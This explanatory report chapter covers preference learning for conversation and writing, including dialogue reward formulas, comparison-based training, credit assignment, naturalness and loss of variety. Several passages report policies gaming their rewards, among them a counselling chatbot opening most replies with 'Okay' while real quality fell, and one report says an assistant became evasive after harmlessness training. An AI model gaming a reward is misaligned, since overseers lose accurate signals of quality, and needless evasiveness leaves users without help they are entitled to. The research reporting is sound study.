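Short passages with a recognisable style are the easiest case for preference learning. A rater can read several in a few seconds, a few thousand choices are enough, and the closest existing classifier may measure something other than the intended style. The main risk is that the policy finds one trick that raters prefer and keeps repeating it. Developers can ask raters to judge several outputs from the same policy together, which makes the repetition easier to notice.

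Pairwise comparisons work well for summaries when the source is short enough for a careful rater to check both summaries against it. With a long report, raters are more tempted to judge by length or familiar phrases, and a separate check of the facts becomes worthwhile.

In translation, the source text fixes most of the meaning and human references are plentiful, so comparisons add less. They are most useful for judging tone and for choosing between accurate versions. Comparisons also require raters who know both languages, though Wu and colleagues noticed that their bilingual raters didn't always fully understand the isolated sentences they were scoring.

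Comparisons are most needed for fiction, where the evidence that they work is weakest. No single reference can represent all the good stories a prompt allows, and general reward models judge fiction poorly. A developer would need to collect choices from people who read the genre and decide whose taste counts when they disagree. Until reward models predict these readers' choices more reliably, using them to choose among finished drafts or for light training is safer than optimising hard against them.

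## Conversation

A program can often check whether someone who phones an automated service to book a table got what they wanted, and researchers have had workable written rewards for this kind of conversation since the 1990s. But no program can check whether a chatbot gave someone what they wanted when they told it about a bad day at work. For conversations like that, researchers tried counting shared words, then rewards built from rules of thumb, and turned to learning from people when both fell short.

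### Conversations with a checkable goal

Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained a telephone service that gave out information about some 150 restaurants in Cambridge. Callers could narrow the search by food, area and price, and could ask for a phone number, address or postcode. The reward for a whole call was

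reward = 20 × success − N

where success is 1 if the caller got what they wanted and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of turns. A success in six turns earns 14 and a failure in six turns earns −6. The formula also implies a rule for asking questions. An extra turn costs 1 and a success is worth 20, so checking whether the caller said "south" pays for itself if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points.

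This is a reasonable summary of what a caller wants, and the service learned quickly from it. With most of the methods the team tried, callers rated about 90% of conversations successful after 400 to 500 training calls.

It is hard to tell whether a call succeeded. In experiments, researchers give paid callers a task in advance, and a program compares the outcome with the task. One caller had to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The caller got the number, forgot about the address and hung up satisfied, so the program recorded a failure and the caller reported a success. When one team trained only on calls where the program and the caller agreed, they needed about 700 calls to get 500 usable ones. Real callers have no assigned task, so the service has to ask them whether the call succeeded, and they may answer carelessly or hang up.

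Su and colleagues therefore fitted a model that predicts whether the caller would rate the conversation successful, and had the service ask only when the prediction was uncertain. It asked about 150 times in 850 calls. Over the last 350 of those calls, callers rated 90.9% of conversations successful, compared with 87.1% for a service that asked every time and treated every answer as correct. But when the service relied on a prediction instead of asking, the model wrongly predicted success for about half of the calls that callers considered failures. Even for restaurant information, the formula was easy to write, but one of its two inputs had to come from people.

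A service can also succeed unpleasantly. The cost per turn is the same for a useful clarification and for a third request to repeat the postcode. Su and colleagues say themselves that a reward based mainly on success may be too simplistic for many commercial uses. Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, replaced success with an estimate of satisfaction. Three experts graded 200 recorded calls to a bus information line from 1 to 5 at every turn, because callers' own ratings vary a great deal. A neural network then learned to predict the grades from features such as the speech recogniser's confidence and whether the system had just repeated a question. The reward became

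reward = 5 × (grade − 1) − N

A six-turn call with the top grade earns 14, the same as a successful call under the older formula, but a call with a grade of 3 earns only 4.

Ultes trained systems with each reward on five new subjects, including hotels and laptops, using simulated callers. With either reward, the systems completed 98% of tasks when they understood everything, and 82% or 83% when they misunderstood 30% of what callers meant. Estimated satisfaction was higher with the satisfaction reward (3.48 compared with 3.31 when there were no errors). That gain is weak evidence, because the network that supplied the reward also supplied the estimate. More impressively, training on the satisfaction network's grades produced systems that met the callers' goals, even though the network had no information about those goals.

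### Sensible replies with no words in common

Open conversation has no clear measure of success, as Cercas Curry, Hastie and Rieser (2017) point out in *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems*. Researchers first borrowed the word-overlap formulas BLEU and ROUGE, using a person's actual next reply as the reference.

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of how comparing a reply with a reference can go wrong. Someone suggests going to see a film. One sensible reply is that the other person hates films and would rather do something active. Another is "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" These replies disagree and needn't share a single word, whereas a good translation at least has to mean the same as its reference.

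To measure the problem, the team asked 25 volunteers from a computer science department to score replies to 20 Twitter conversations and 20 technical ones about the Ubuntu operating system from 1 to 5. Each conversation had five replies, ranging from a random sentence to one written by a person. The table shows how closely several measures matched the volunteers' ranking of the replies, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

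| Measure | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, runs of one or two words | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, runs of one to four words | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Best of three measures of similar word meaning | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Half of the volunteers against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the automatic measures had a statistically significant correlation on Ubuntu. The correlation of 0.36 on Twitter came partly from trivial matches, since it fell to 0.20 when the team removed punctuation and common words such as "the".

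The last row overstates how much individual people agree, because each half averages the scores of about a dozen volunteers, which smooths out their differences. Individual volunteers agreed only moderately, with a typical score of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a reward model also learns from many people's judgements, so the higher figure is more relevant. People share a standard for judging replies that word overlap barely reflects.

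Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, collected human scores for 4,104 replies on Twitter and found an even lower correlation for BLEU, about 0.04. They then trained a neural network to predict the scores, and its predictions for new conversations reached a correlation of 0.43. A version that was given the conversation but no reference reply reached 0.37. This result matters more for training, because a developer who wants to score a policy's replies to new messages will rarely have a reference for each one. Each reply had only one human score, so random variation between scorers kept every method's correlation well below 1.

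People can also judge whole conversations reliably. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022), paid workers each chatted with five chatbots about a topic of their choice. After at least ten messages, they rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with statements about the conversation, such as that it was fun. A sixth chatbot produced scrambled nonsense, and the researchers discarded workers who didn't rate it clearly lower. They ran the study twice with the same ten chatbots, and the average scores from the two rounds correlated at 0.97. BLEU scores correlated with these ratings at −0.88, so people tended to like chatbots with higher BLEU scores less. The exact figure is uncertain with only ten chatbots, but training on BLEU here would probably have made conversations worse.

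### A reward written for good conversation

When a reply can't be compared with a reference, developers can try to define what makes a reply good. The clearest attempt is *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016). Chatbots of the time learned to imitate dialogue from film subtitles, and often said "I don't know" because it fits after almost anything. When two copies talked to each other, they would repeat "See you later" back and forth endlessly. The team wrote a reward with a separate term for each quality they thought the replies lacked.

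One term measures how easy a message is to answer. The researchers listed eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea". For a message a, they calculated how likely the original chatbot was to answer with each dull reply s, which has n words:

ease = −average over the eight replies of (1/n) log p(s | a)

A message that is unlikely to draw a dull reply gets a high score.

Another term rewards saying something new. The chatbot's network turns each message into a vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. If h and h′ are the vectors for a speaker's last two messages, then

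novelty = −log cos(h, h′)

When the vectors point in the same direction, the cosine is 1 and the novelty is 0. A cosine of 0.9 gives a novelty of 0.11, and a cosine of 0.3 gives 1.20.

These two terms alone would reward a stream of unrelated questions, so the last term measures coherence. If q is the message that a answers, and the lengths of the two are n(q) and n(a), then

coherence = (1/n(a)) log p(a | conversation so far) + (1/n(q)) log p′(q | a)

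where p′ comes from a second model that works backwards and guesses the question from the answer. "I don't know" may do well on the first half of this sum but does badly on the second, because nobody could guess the question from it. The full reward is

reward = 0.25 × ease + 0.25 × novelty + 0.5 × coherence

Suppose someone asks the chatbot's age. If adding "why are you asking?" to "I'm 16" halves the probability per word of every dull reply, ease rises by log 2 and the reward by 0.25 × 0.69, or 0.17. The longer answer may be less predictable, but even if coherence falls by 0.2, which lowers the reward by 0.1, adding the question still increases the reward overall. The trained chatbot did tend to end its messages with questions.

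Li and colleagues trained the policy by letting two copies of it talk for up to five turns, with later rewards counting towards earlier messages. They compared it with a chatbot they trained for coherence alone. Three judges looked at each of 500 single replies and 200 simulated conversations.

| What the judges compared | Full reward won | Coherence alone won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a single reply | 40% | 36% | 24% |
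| Ease of answering a single reply | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Quality of a whole conversation | 72% | 12% | 16% |

A written reward clearly can improve conversation, but people comparing single replies would have missed almost all of the improvement. However, all the conversations were between two copies of the same chatbot, and the judges read them without taking part. Much of the 72% may come from avoiding an endless exchange of goodbyes.

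The new policy also produced an endless exchange. In one conversation the two copies keep asking each other's name and age, and the answers are always Daniel and twelve. The loop scores well on every part of the reward because each message is coherent, easy to answer and different from the same speaker's previous message, which is the only one the novelty term compares it with. The policy couldn't have learned to avoid the loop anyway, because it received only the last two messages. A developer could compare each message with all the earlier ones, but that would penalise a speaker for returning to something the other person said at the start, which good listeners do.

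Li and colleagues saw this as a general limitation of manually defined rewards. They write that such a reward "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects that define an ideal conversation", and that ideally the rewards would come from people.

### Learning from how people react

People give some of that feedback without being asked, by typing more when a conversation interests them, or by laughing or getting annoyed. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, put more than 40 chatbots on a website and recorded 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's reply. They calculated rewards from what users did next, such as how positive their words were and how often they typed "ha". Training used only the recorded conversations, so the team could test each policy before releasing it to the public.

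The researchers also trained policies on one signal at a time. Paid workers talked to these policies and rated them from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including fluency and empathy.

| Source of reward | Quality (1 to 7) | Sum of all five ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Positive words from the user | 2.47 | 15.40 |
| Questions asked by the chatbot | 2.29 | 14.71 |
| Number of words the user typed | 2.11 | 13.70 |
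| Length of the conversation | 2.20 | 13.57 |
| Users' upvotes and downvotes | 2.14 | 13.00 |
| Laughter from the user | 1.96 | 12.98 |

Jaques and colleagues conclude that reactions are a more practical source of reward than votes, which users rarely cast even when instructed to. The margins of error are about 0.3 to 0.4 for quality and 1.4 to 1.9 for the sum, so chance could explain much of the ranking, and none of the chatbots was good. More seriously, the policies trained on reactions drew more positive reactions than the chatbot they started from, but people did not rate their quality higher.

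The one reward that depended only on the chatbot's own behaviour was the easiest to exploit. Without a KL penalty, the policy asked a question in every message and filled each one to the 30-token limit, with lines such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it stayed fluent and became polite and cheerful, presumably because users had responded well to that.

Users' reactions are also hard to interpret. Jaques and colleagues reward long conversations as a sign of interest, while the restaurant service loses a point for every turn because a long call suggests trouble. A general chatbot has both kinds of conversation, so someone who sends ten messages about their deposit may be enjoying the discussion or still waiting for an answer. Users' moods also affect what they type, and some users react warmly to flattery.

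Work from the past year or so has moved towards reactions with a clearer meaning. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) deals with customer conversations in which an outcome, such as a resolved problem or a purchase, may become known after any message from the customer. The goal is checkable, as it was in the restaurant service, but here real customers reveal the outcome in the course of their own business, so nobody has to set them a task. The outcome still has to be chosen carefully, because a shop's purchase records don't show whether a customer found what they needed or gave in to pressure.

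### Comparing an assistant's replies

A user's reaction concerns only the reply they received. A positive reaction may mean that the reply was good, or that the user was in a good mood and would have thanked the chatbot for anything. A comparison removes this uncertainty because both replies answer the same message from the same person.

Two studies from 2022 established comparisons as the standard way to train assistants. In one, Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI's InstructGPT models. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's replies to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 also received examples of how to follow instructions. Raters even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. These results are strong evidence about following instructions but weaker evidence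 about conversation, because only about 8% of the prompts were chats.

The other study, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), did use conversations. Workers wrote to a model about whatever they liked and saw two replies at every turn. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one, which training treated as the worse reply. The first round produced about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, or around four per conversation. The team later collected comparisons of replies from its newest policies and retrained roughly every week.

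The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 77% that Stiennon and colleagues reached for summaries. Training on their choices still produced a much better assistant. The harmful conversations taught the policy what to avoid, but nobody had picked out a good answer to a harmful request, and the policy often became evasive.

Developers who want feedback throughout a chat still usually have people compare replies at every turn, and the chosen reply continues the conversation. According to Lambert, though, developers more often collect a preference only on the final message. A conversation with feedback at each turn can supply a training example for each reply the policy had to make, but developers have to be careful that this doesn't bias the data. Lambert also asks who should judge. A second person might be less inclined than the user to favour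 a reply that agrees with the user, but there isn't time for that person to read a live conversation before it continues.

*Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version of preference learning without human raters. The system generates several spoken replies to each user turn, then uses automatic scores for meaning, sound and style to pair a preferred reply with a rejected one. This method still compares only single turns.

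### Comparing whole conversations

The best reply to one message may not lead to the best conversation. Suppose the tenant from the start of this report asks about the deposit without saying which country they live in. Reply A gives two paragraphs of general advice, and reply B asks where the property is. A rater who sees only these replies may well choose A, because B contains no advice. But B lets the user say that they live in Scotland and get the name of the right tribunal within two messages, which takes longer after A.

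A rater who compares the two complete conversations can see this. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes a general shift towards training on complete conversations. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) provides some evidence for this approach from a simulated classroom, in which Google's Gemini model was prompted to play a teacher and a student discussing a random topic. The preferences between lessons followed a written description of effective learning. Policies trained on preferences between whole lessons did significantly better than policies trained one turn at a time. Learning directly from the preferences also worked better than first fitting a reward model.

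The student and the preferences in that experiment were both artificial, and a simulated student doesn't get bored or pretend to understand. The result is good evidence that feedback on whole conversations can teach a policy to plan ahead, but weaker evidence about whether human raters could provide that feedback well enough.

*MUSIC* (2025), a paper on reward models for long conversations, notes that comparing two conversations takes much more time and effort than comparing two replies, because the conversations may differ slightly in many places. It also notes that in most existing preference data the two conversations are identical until the last reply, so a reward model trained on them gets little practice in judging a whole conversation. *MUSIC* generates additional pairs that differ over several turns. Reward models trained with these pairs agreed more often with Gemini 1.5 Pro about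 which of two conversations was better, and did no worse on single replies. Agreement with another model is convenient to test, but it doesn't show whether users would agree as well.

Developers can make conversations easier to compare by splitting the judgment into narrower questions. *Expectation Confirmation Preference Optimization for Multi-Turn Conversational Recommendation Agent* (2025) includes instructions for comparing two conversations in which a system recommends products or films. The judge decides which system adapted better to changes in what the user wanted, which was more coherent, and which guided the user better, then gives an overall verdict. Each answer can be a tie. Answering these questions makes the judge less likely to decide based on the last message alone. However, someone has to choose the questions, and a conversation can be good in ways that none of them covers.

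### Which turn earned the preference?

When a rater chooses between whole conversations, the policy has to learn from that one choice how to write each of its replies. Researchers call this difficulty the credit assignment problem.

Suppose the four replies in conversation A are worth 2, 1, −2 and 2, and those in conversation B are worth 1, 1, 0 and 0. A has the higher total, 3 against 2, so a rater prefers it. If the algorithm treats the conversation as a single unit, it makes all four of A's replies more probable, including the third, which was worse than any reply in B.

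Over many conversations such mistakes tend to cancel out, because bad replies occur more often in conversations that lose. But the information about any one reply becomes fainter as conversations get longer. If the qualities of the replies vary equally and independently, the correlation between the quality of one reply and the total for a conversation with T replies is

1 / √T

which is 0.5 for four replies and 0.2 for 25. The same difficulty affects systems that use tools to solve problems in many steps. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) trains such a system on preferences between complete attempts, and describes the supervision as coarse.

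Comparing conversations that share a beginning helps. *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method called REFUEL that does this. If two conversations are identical for the first two replies and then diverge, the difference between their totals is

(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄) − (r₁ + r₂ + r₃′ + r₄′) = (r₃ + r₄) − (r₃′ + r₄′)

Both conversations share the first two replies, so the difference between them comes from the third reply or its effects. Chance still plays some part, because the user might have responded differently to the same reply, but averaging over several continuations reduces it. The method requires returning to the same point in the conversation, which is easy with a simulated user but not with a real one, who remembers what happened the first time.

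Other methods in the survey learn to estimate how the rest of the conversation will go after each possible reply. A reply such as "Where is the property?" then earns credit immediately for the better advice it makes possible. *Iterative Policy Optimization* uses such an estimate to break training on whole conversations into a series of single-reply problems, which existing RLHF software can handle. The estimate comes from a learned model, which can be wrong in the same ways as a reward model.

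Better credit assignment would not fix a faulty reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) describes a counselling chatbot whose reward model had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. The researchers first trained the chatbot one reply at a time. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. The reward model's score kept rising, but the chatbot's score on a separate benchmark of support conversations peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37.

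Beginning a reply with "Okay" is harmless once, but a reward model that scores each reply in isolation can't detect that the chatbot begins most of its replies that way. Baldo and colleagues therefore tried training on longer exchanges. The chatbot wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each one using the earlier replies as context. The reward for the conversation was the average of these scores, and the algorithm applied it equally to every word the chatbot had written.

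The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. The chatbot still had some of its earlier habits, such as asking several questions at once or offering the patient options. Averaging discarded information about which reply had scored well, but that can't be the main cause of the decline, because the same decline had occurred when each reply had its own score. The reward model had learned to favour certain habits in a reply, and its scores did not change when its input showed the chatbot repeating them.

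## How preference feedback makes responses more appropriate or natural

Preference training can improve some qualities of chatbots like the counselling one but not others, and researchers often use one word for several qualities.

### Four qualities of a reply

A reply is appropriate if it fits the situation and its norms, and natural if it reads like something a fluent person would write. It is typical if people often write similar things, and preferred if raters choose it over the alternative. Good replies often have all four qualities, but a reply can have any one without the other three. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their father died on Tuesday and asks how to tell their manager they won't be at work.

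| Reply | Its only quality |
|---|---|
| "I feel with you. Write to the manager today a short message with the news." | Appropriate |
| "Tell him your dad finally found a way out of cleaning the gutters." | Natural |
| "This comment has been removed by a moderator." | Typical |
| A guide to bereavement law in 14 countries, with a table | Preferred, if raters reward thoroughness |

"I don't know" is both natural and typical, but it seldom helps anyone.

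Some definitions of naturalness also include appropriateness and typicality. In *The Art of Asking* (2025), a prompt for a model judge defines sounding natural as using common phrasing, an appropriate tone and a native speaker's idioms. A judge that follows this definition could mark down an unusual sentence that native speakers would admire. The scoring guide in *CultureConverse* (2026) instead distinguishes naturalness from typicality.

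Measurements also show that sounding human and being preferred are different qualities. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, had six commercial systems speak 120 remarks that actors had improvised as customer-service staff. Half the listeners answered "Which agent sounds more like a real person?" and the other half answered "Which agent would you prefer to talk to?" Listeners chose the synthetic voice over the actor 19% of the time when asked which sounded more real and 36% of the time when asked which they preferred. One system was as popular as the actors, at 49%, though listeners could tell it apart from them. Another had a 68% chance of beating an average system on sounding real but only a 49% chance on preference.

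Written replies show a similar gap. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) measured human-like tone by comparing the probability a language model assigns to a text after "He said" or "She said" with the probability it assigns to the same text after "It said". In five large collections of preferences, the replies people preferred were slightly less human-like on average, by at most about 4%, though greetings were an exception. Some participants found phrases such as "happy to help" wordy, and others disliked a machine claiming to feel sorry. A chatbot that says it is spending the day with its four sisters may sound natural, but the remark is inappropriate because it is false.

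A developer who asks only which reply is better will therefore get preferences that mix these qualities in unknown proportions. One solution is to also ask for ratings of each quality. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes regularly collecting both pairwise choices and ratings of separate attributes of conversation, and using both to calibrate the reward model.

### Reweighting what the model can already say

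The exact formula behind direct preference optimisation gives the policy that earns the most reward after the KL penalty:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

As before, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof. If a policy is the best one, moving a sliver of probability from one reply to another can't improve it. Adding a little probability to reply y changes the penalised reward at a rate of

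r(x, y) − β( log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + 1 )

so this rate must be the same for every reply. Rearranging gives log π = log π₀ + r/β + a constant, which is the formula above. The same expression is much older than chatbots. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out that physicists call it the Boltzmann distribution, and that researchers on language models largely rediscovered results from control theory.

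Suppose the starting model can give only three replies to the person whose father died. It usually just offers condolences, sometimes adds a short message for the person to send to the manager, and occasionally asks how the two normally keep in touch.

| Reply | Starting probability | Reward | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condolence only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
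| Condolence and draft message | 0.25 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Question | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

For β = 1, the three factors are exp(0) = 1, exp(2) = 7.39 and exp(1) = 2.72. Multiplying them by the starting probabilities gives 0.70, 1.85 and 0.14, and dividing each by their sum, 2.68, gives the probabilities in the table. Halving β squares each factor, so the draft message gets nearly all the probability.

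The question has a higher reward than the bare condolence, yet its probability hardly changes at β = 1 and halves at β = 0.5. Training makes a reply more common only if its factor exceeds the average factor across the starting model's replies. A good reply can therefore become rarer because a better one exists, which is an early sign of the loss of variety described below.

Under the formula, a reply that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. Preference training therefore makes rare good replies common, but it doesn't teach the model a language it has never learned.

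The penalty also protects fluency, even if raters never judge it. Suppose a garbled reply starts out a million times less probable than a fluent one. To become equally probable, it needs a reward that is higher by

β × log(1,000,000) = 13.8β

That is almost 14 points with β = 1, which a reward model is unlikely to award by mistake, but only 0.69 points with β = 0.05, which is a much more plausible error. Real training only approximates the best policy, so the penalty's actual effect may differ from these figures.

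### Naturalness before and after training

The most direct recent test of naturalness with human raters used speech. In *GSRM*, Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model at Meta on people's five-point ratings of recorded conversations, which covered qualities such as intonation, pacing and whether the emotion suited the context. They then used the reward model to train a speaking chatbot on 9,200 spoken prompts, and asked people to compare its replies with those of the original version. People rated the trained version more natural in 82% of comparisons and the original more natural in 12%. They also preferred the trained version by 74% to 18% on tone and 60% to 10% on pacing.

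These are large improvements by the standards of this field, but every reported percentage is an even number, which suggests that the test used only about 50 prompts. The reward also covered the wording of the replies, using labels from language models, so the voice may not account for the whole gain. The raters gave scores instead of comparing pairs, so the experiment is stronger evidence for learning naturalness from people than for using pairwise comparisons.

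It does offer good evidence that naturalness of speech is hard to capture without fresh human judgements. Two existing programs that predict naturalness had slightly negative correlations with raters' scores on one of Meta's test sets and weak positive ones on the other. On the second set, the new reward model's correlation with raters was 0.47, close to the 0.53 between two halves of the raters. All three automatic scores that Girard and colleagues tried on their customer-service recordings ranked the human actors below every synthetic voice, although listeners found the actors the most human. Training on those scores could make a voice less natural.

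For text, preference training may preserve naturalness more than it creates it. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) started with a model trained on a large amount of Norwegian text. They trained one copy to imitate answers machine-translated from English. They trained another by reinforcement learning on its own Norwegian replies, which a language model scored for general quality, such as correctness and concision, but not for fluency.

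Five native speakers then compared 300 pairs of replies for fluency, with ties allowed. The policy trained by reinforcement learning beat the imitating one 67.5% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. It won roughly half of these comparisons outright, tied about a third and lost about one in six. It also beat its own judge 91.8% of the time. Across eight different judges, a judge's fluency had almost no correlation (0.07) with the fluency of the policy it trained.

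The formula for the best policy would predict this result, because a judge that writes clumsy Norwegian can still help a fluent policy choose among its own fluent replies. Samuel and colleagues attribute the result to training on the policy's own samples. They also used a KL penalty but didn't test its contribution separately. Even brief initial training on translated answers left the final policy less fluent, so a policy can lose naturalness before preference training begins.

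Preference training can sometimes make a model's writing in other languages less like English. Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, found that models writing Chinese used English sentence patterns, such as "the winner was announced", which is grammatical in Chinese but sounds stiff. The team used existing Chinese answers as the preferred replies and translated them into English and back to make the rejected ones, so they needed no raters. After direct preference optimisation on question answering, a measure of how far Llama 3.1's sentence structures differed from people's fell from 12.2 to 9.4, but the model's choice of words barely changed.

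Guo and colleagues had no human test to confirm the improvement. When they tried to collect judgements, people found it hard to judge naturalness from single texts. A stiff passive sentence is unremarkable on its own, but fifty of them in a hundred pages suggest a translation. The team therefore defines a model's naturalness by whether a group of native speakers could have produced the whole set of its texts, which can't be determined by comparing two replies.

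The evidence on appropriateness is thinner. *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues* (2025) studied a chatbot that switched between small talk and tasks such as booking. It measured "transition naturalness", which is about appropriateness because it depends on whether each switch suited the context. The chatbot beat GPT-4o on this measure in 11.3% of comparisons after imitation training and in 33.7% after preference training. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also chosen the preferred replies for training, so the gain partly reflects the chatbot's learning Gemini's preferences. Human judges favoured the final version over GPT-4o in more than 70% of 77 dialogues, but they never compared it with the version before preference training.

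To make a model's replies less human-like, Cheng and colleagues trained it on 500 pairs in which people had preferred the less human-like reply. This changed the tone, but when people compared the results, they chose the new model's reply 40% of the time and the original's 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Training on average preferences from old data therefore didn't clearly improve replies for new users, some of whom liked the original because it was friendlier.

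### Why familiar wording wins

Raters may prefer a reply partly because they have read many like it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it to research in psychology, which has found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. They write the learned reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x) + noise

where r_true is how good the reply really is. The logarithm is larger for text that the starting model finds more probable, which serves as a measure of how typical it is. If α is above zero, raters give typical wording extra credit.

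To estimate α, the team used a dataset in which people had scored each reply for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the more typical reply tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one language model as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of error of 0.07.

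The correlation is well established, but not all of it should be called bias. Two equally correct replies can differ in clarity, and clear writing is probably easier for a language model to predict, so more predictable replies may deserve some of the extra credit they get.

Whatever its cause, the effect on training can be large. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

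and ∝ means "is proportional to". Take three jokes that are equally good and have starting probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and training squares the probabilities before rescaling them. The results are 0.88, 0.11 and less than 0.01. The third joke was as funny as the others, but the policy now almost never tells it. A weaker penalty makes this worse, because γ rises as β falls. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), collecting more preferences doesn't remove the effect, since the additional raters have the same tendency.

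Researchers call a severe loss of variety "mode collapse." Zhang and colleagues measured it in Tulu 3, an open model whose developers published versions from each stage of training. Zhang's team had each version continue the same poems many times and calculated how much the continuations differed in meaning, on a scale where 0% means they were all alike. Variety was 45.4% before imitation or preference training, 20.8% after imitation training and 10.8% after preference training.

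Imitation removed more variety than preference training did, although preference training then halved what was left. Results for imitation vary across other studies. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which imitation preserved variety and preference training reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that imitation can increase or reduce variety depending on the model and the data, and that some models are more varied than the writing they should match. The evidence that preference training reduces variety is more consistent.

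Readers recognise the resulting style. Zhang and colleagues asked a model several times for a story starting "Without a goodbye". In all three stories they print, a woman called Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. Each opening is competent, and a rater who saw only one might reasonably choose it, just as raters in 2019 repeatedly chose text with smiling policemen. Raters aren't responsible for every such habit, though. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also cites research that traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in the data its developers had used for later training.

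### Getting the variety back

If training has made some replies rare without deleting them, a different prompt may bring them back. Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, is to ask the model for five replies and the probability of each, instead of one reply. For "Without a goodbye", the model then wrote stories about an email from an old friend, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing in the middle of a song. On the poem task, the fully preference-trained version of Tulu kept about two thirds of its original variety with this prompt, compared with about a quarter when asked for one poem at a time.

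People also noticed the difference. They rated how dissimilar pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for several at once. The probabilities added little, but they mattered more for poems and stories. Zhang and colleagues report that quality generally held up, though the simpler versions of the method lowered it somewhat, especially in smaller models. A language model judged the quality, and such judges are unreliable on creative writing, so the evidence is stronger for the gain in variety than for quality.

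Another remedy changes the model's weights directly. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) tested this on a task that calls for unrelated words. Each model's ten most common words made up about a quarter of its output, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most common for models from three families. The method cut the share of the ten most common words by 10.2 percentage points.

Developers can also encourage variety during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one method that favours good but rare replies when choosing preference pairs, and another that rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. These methods are a better fit than prompting if the policy will serve people who don't know to ask for five answers. But for many requests, variety has no value in itself. Someone who needs a message for their manager wants one good draft and doesn't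 care whether a stranger got the same one.

### Whose norms?

People disagree about whether a reply to a bereaved person should mention that person's faith. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four replies to each, including a balanced one and two that leaned towards opposite values. Some of these pairs contrasted traditional with secular values, and others contrasted an emphasis on security with an emphasis on self-expression.

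People's choices varied widely within every country and averaged near the balanced reply. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests in English. Almost all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and only 41% of people had preferences within the range the models covered.

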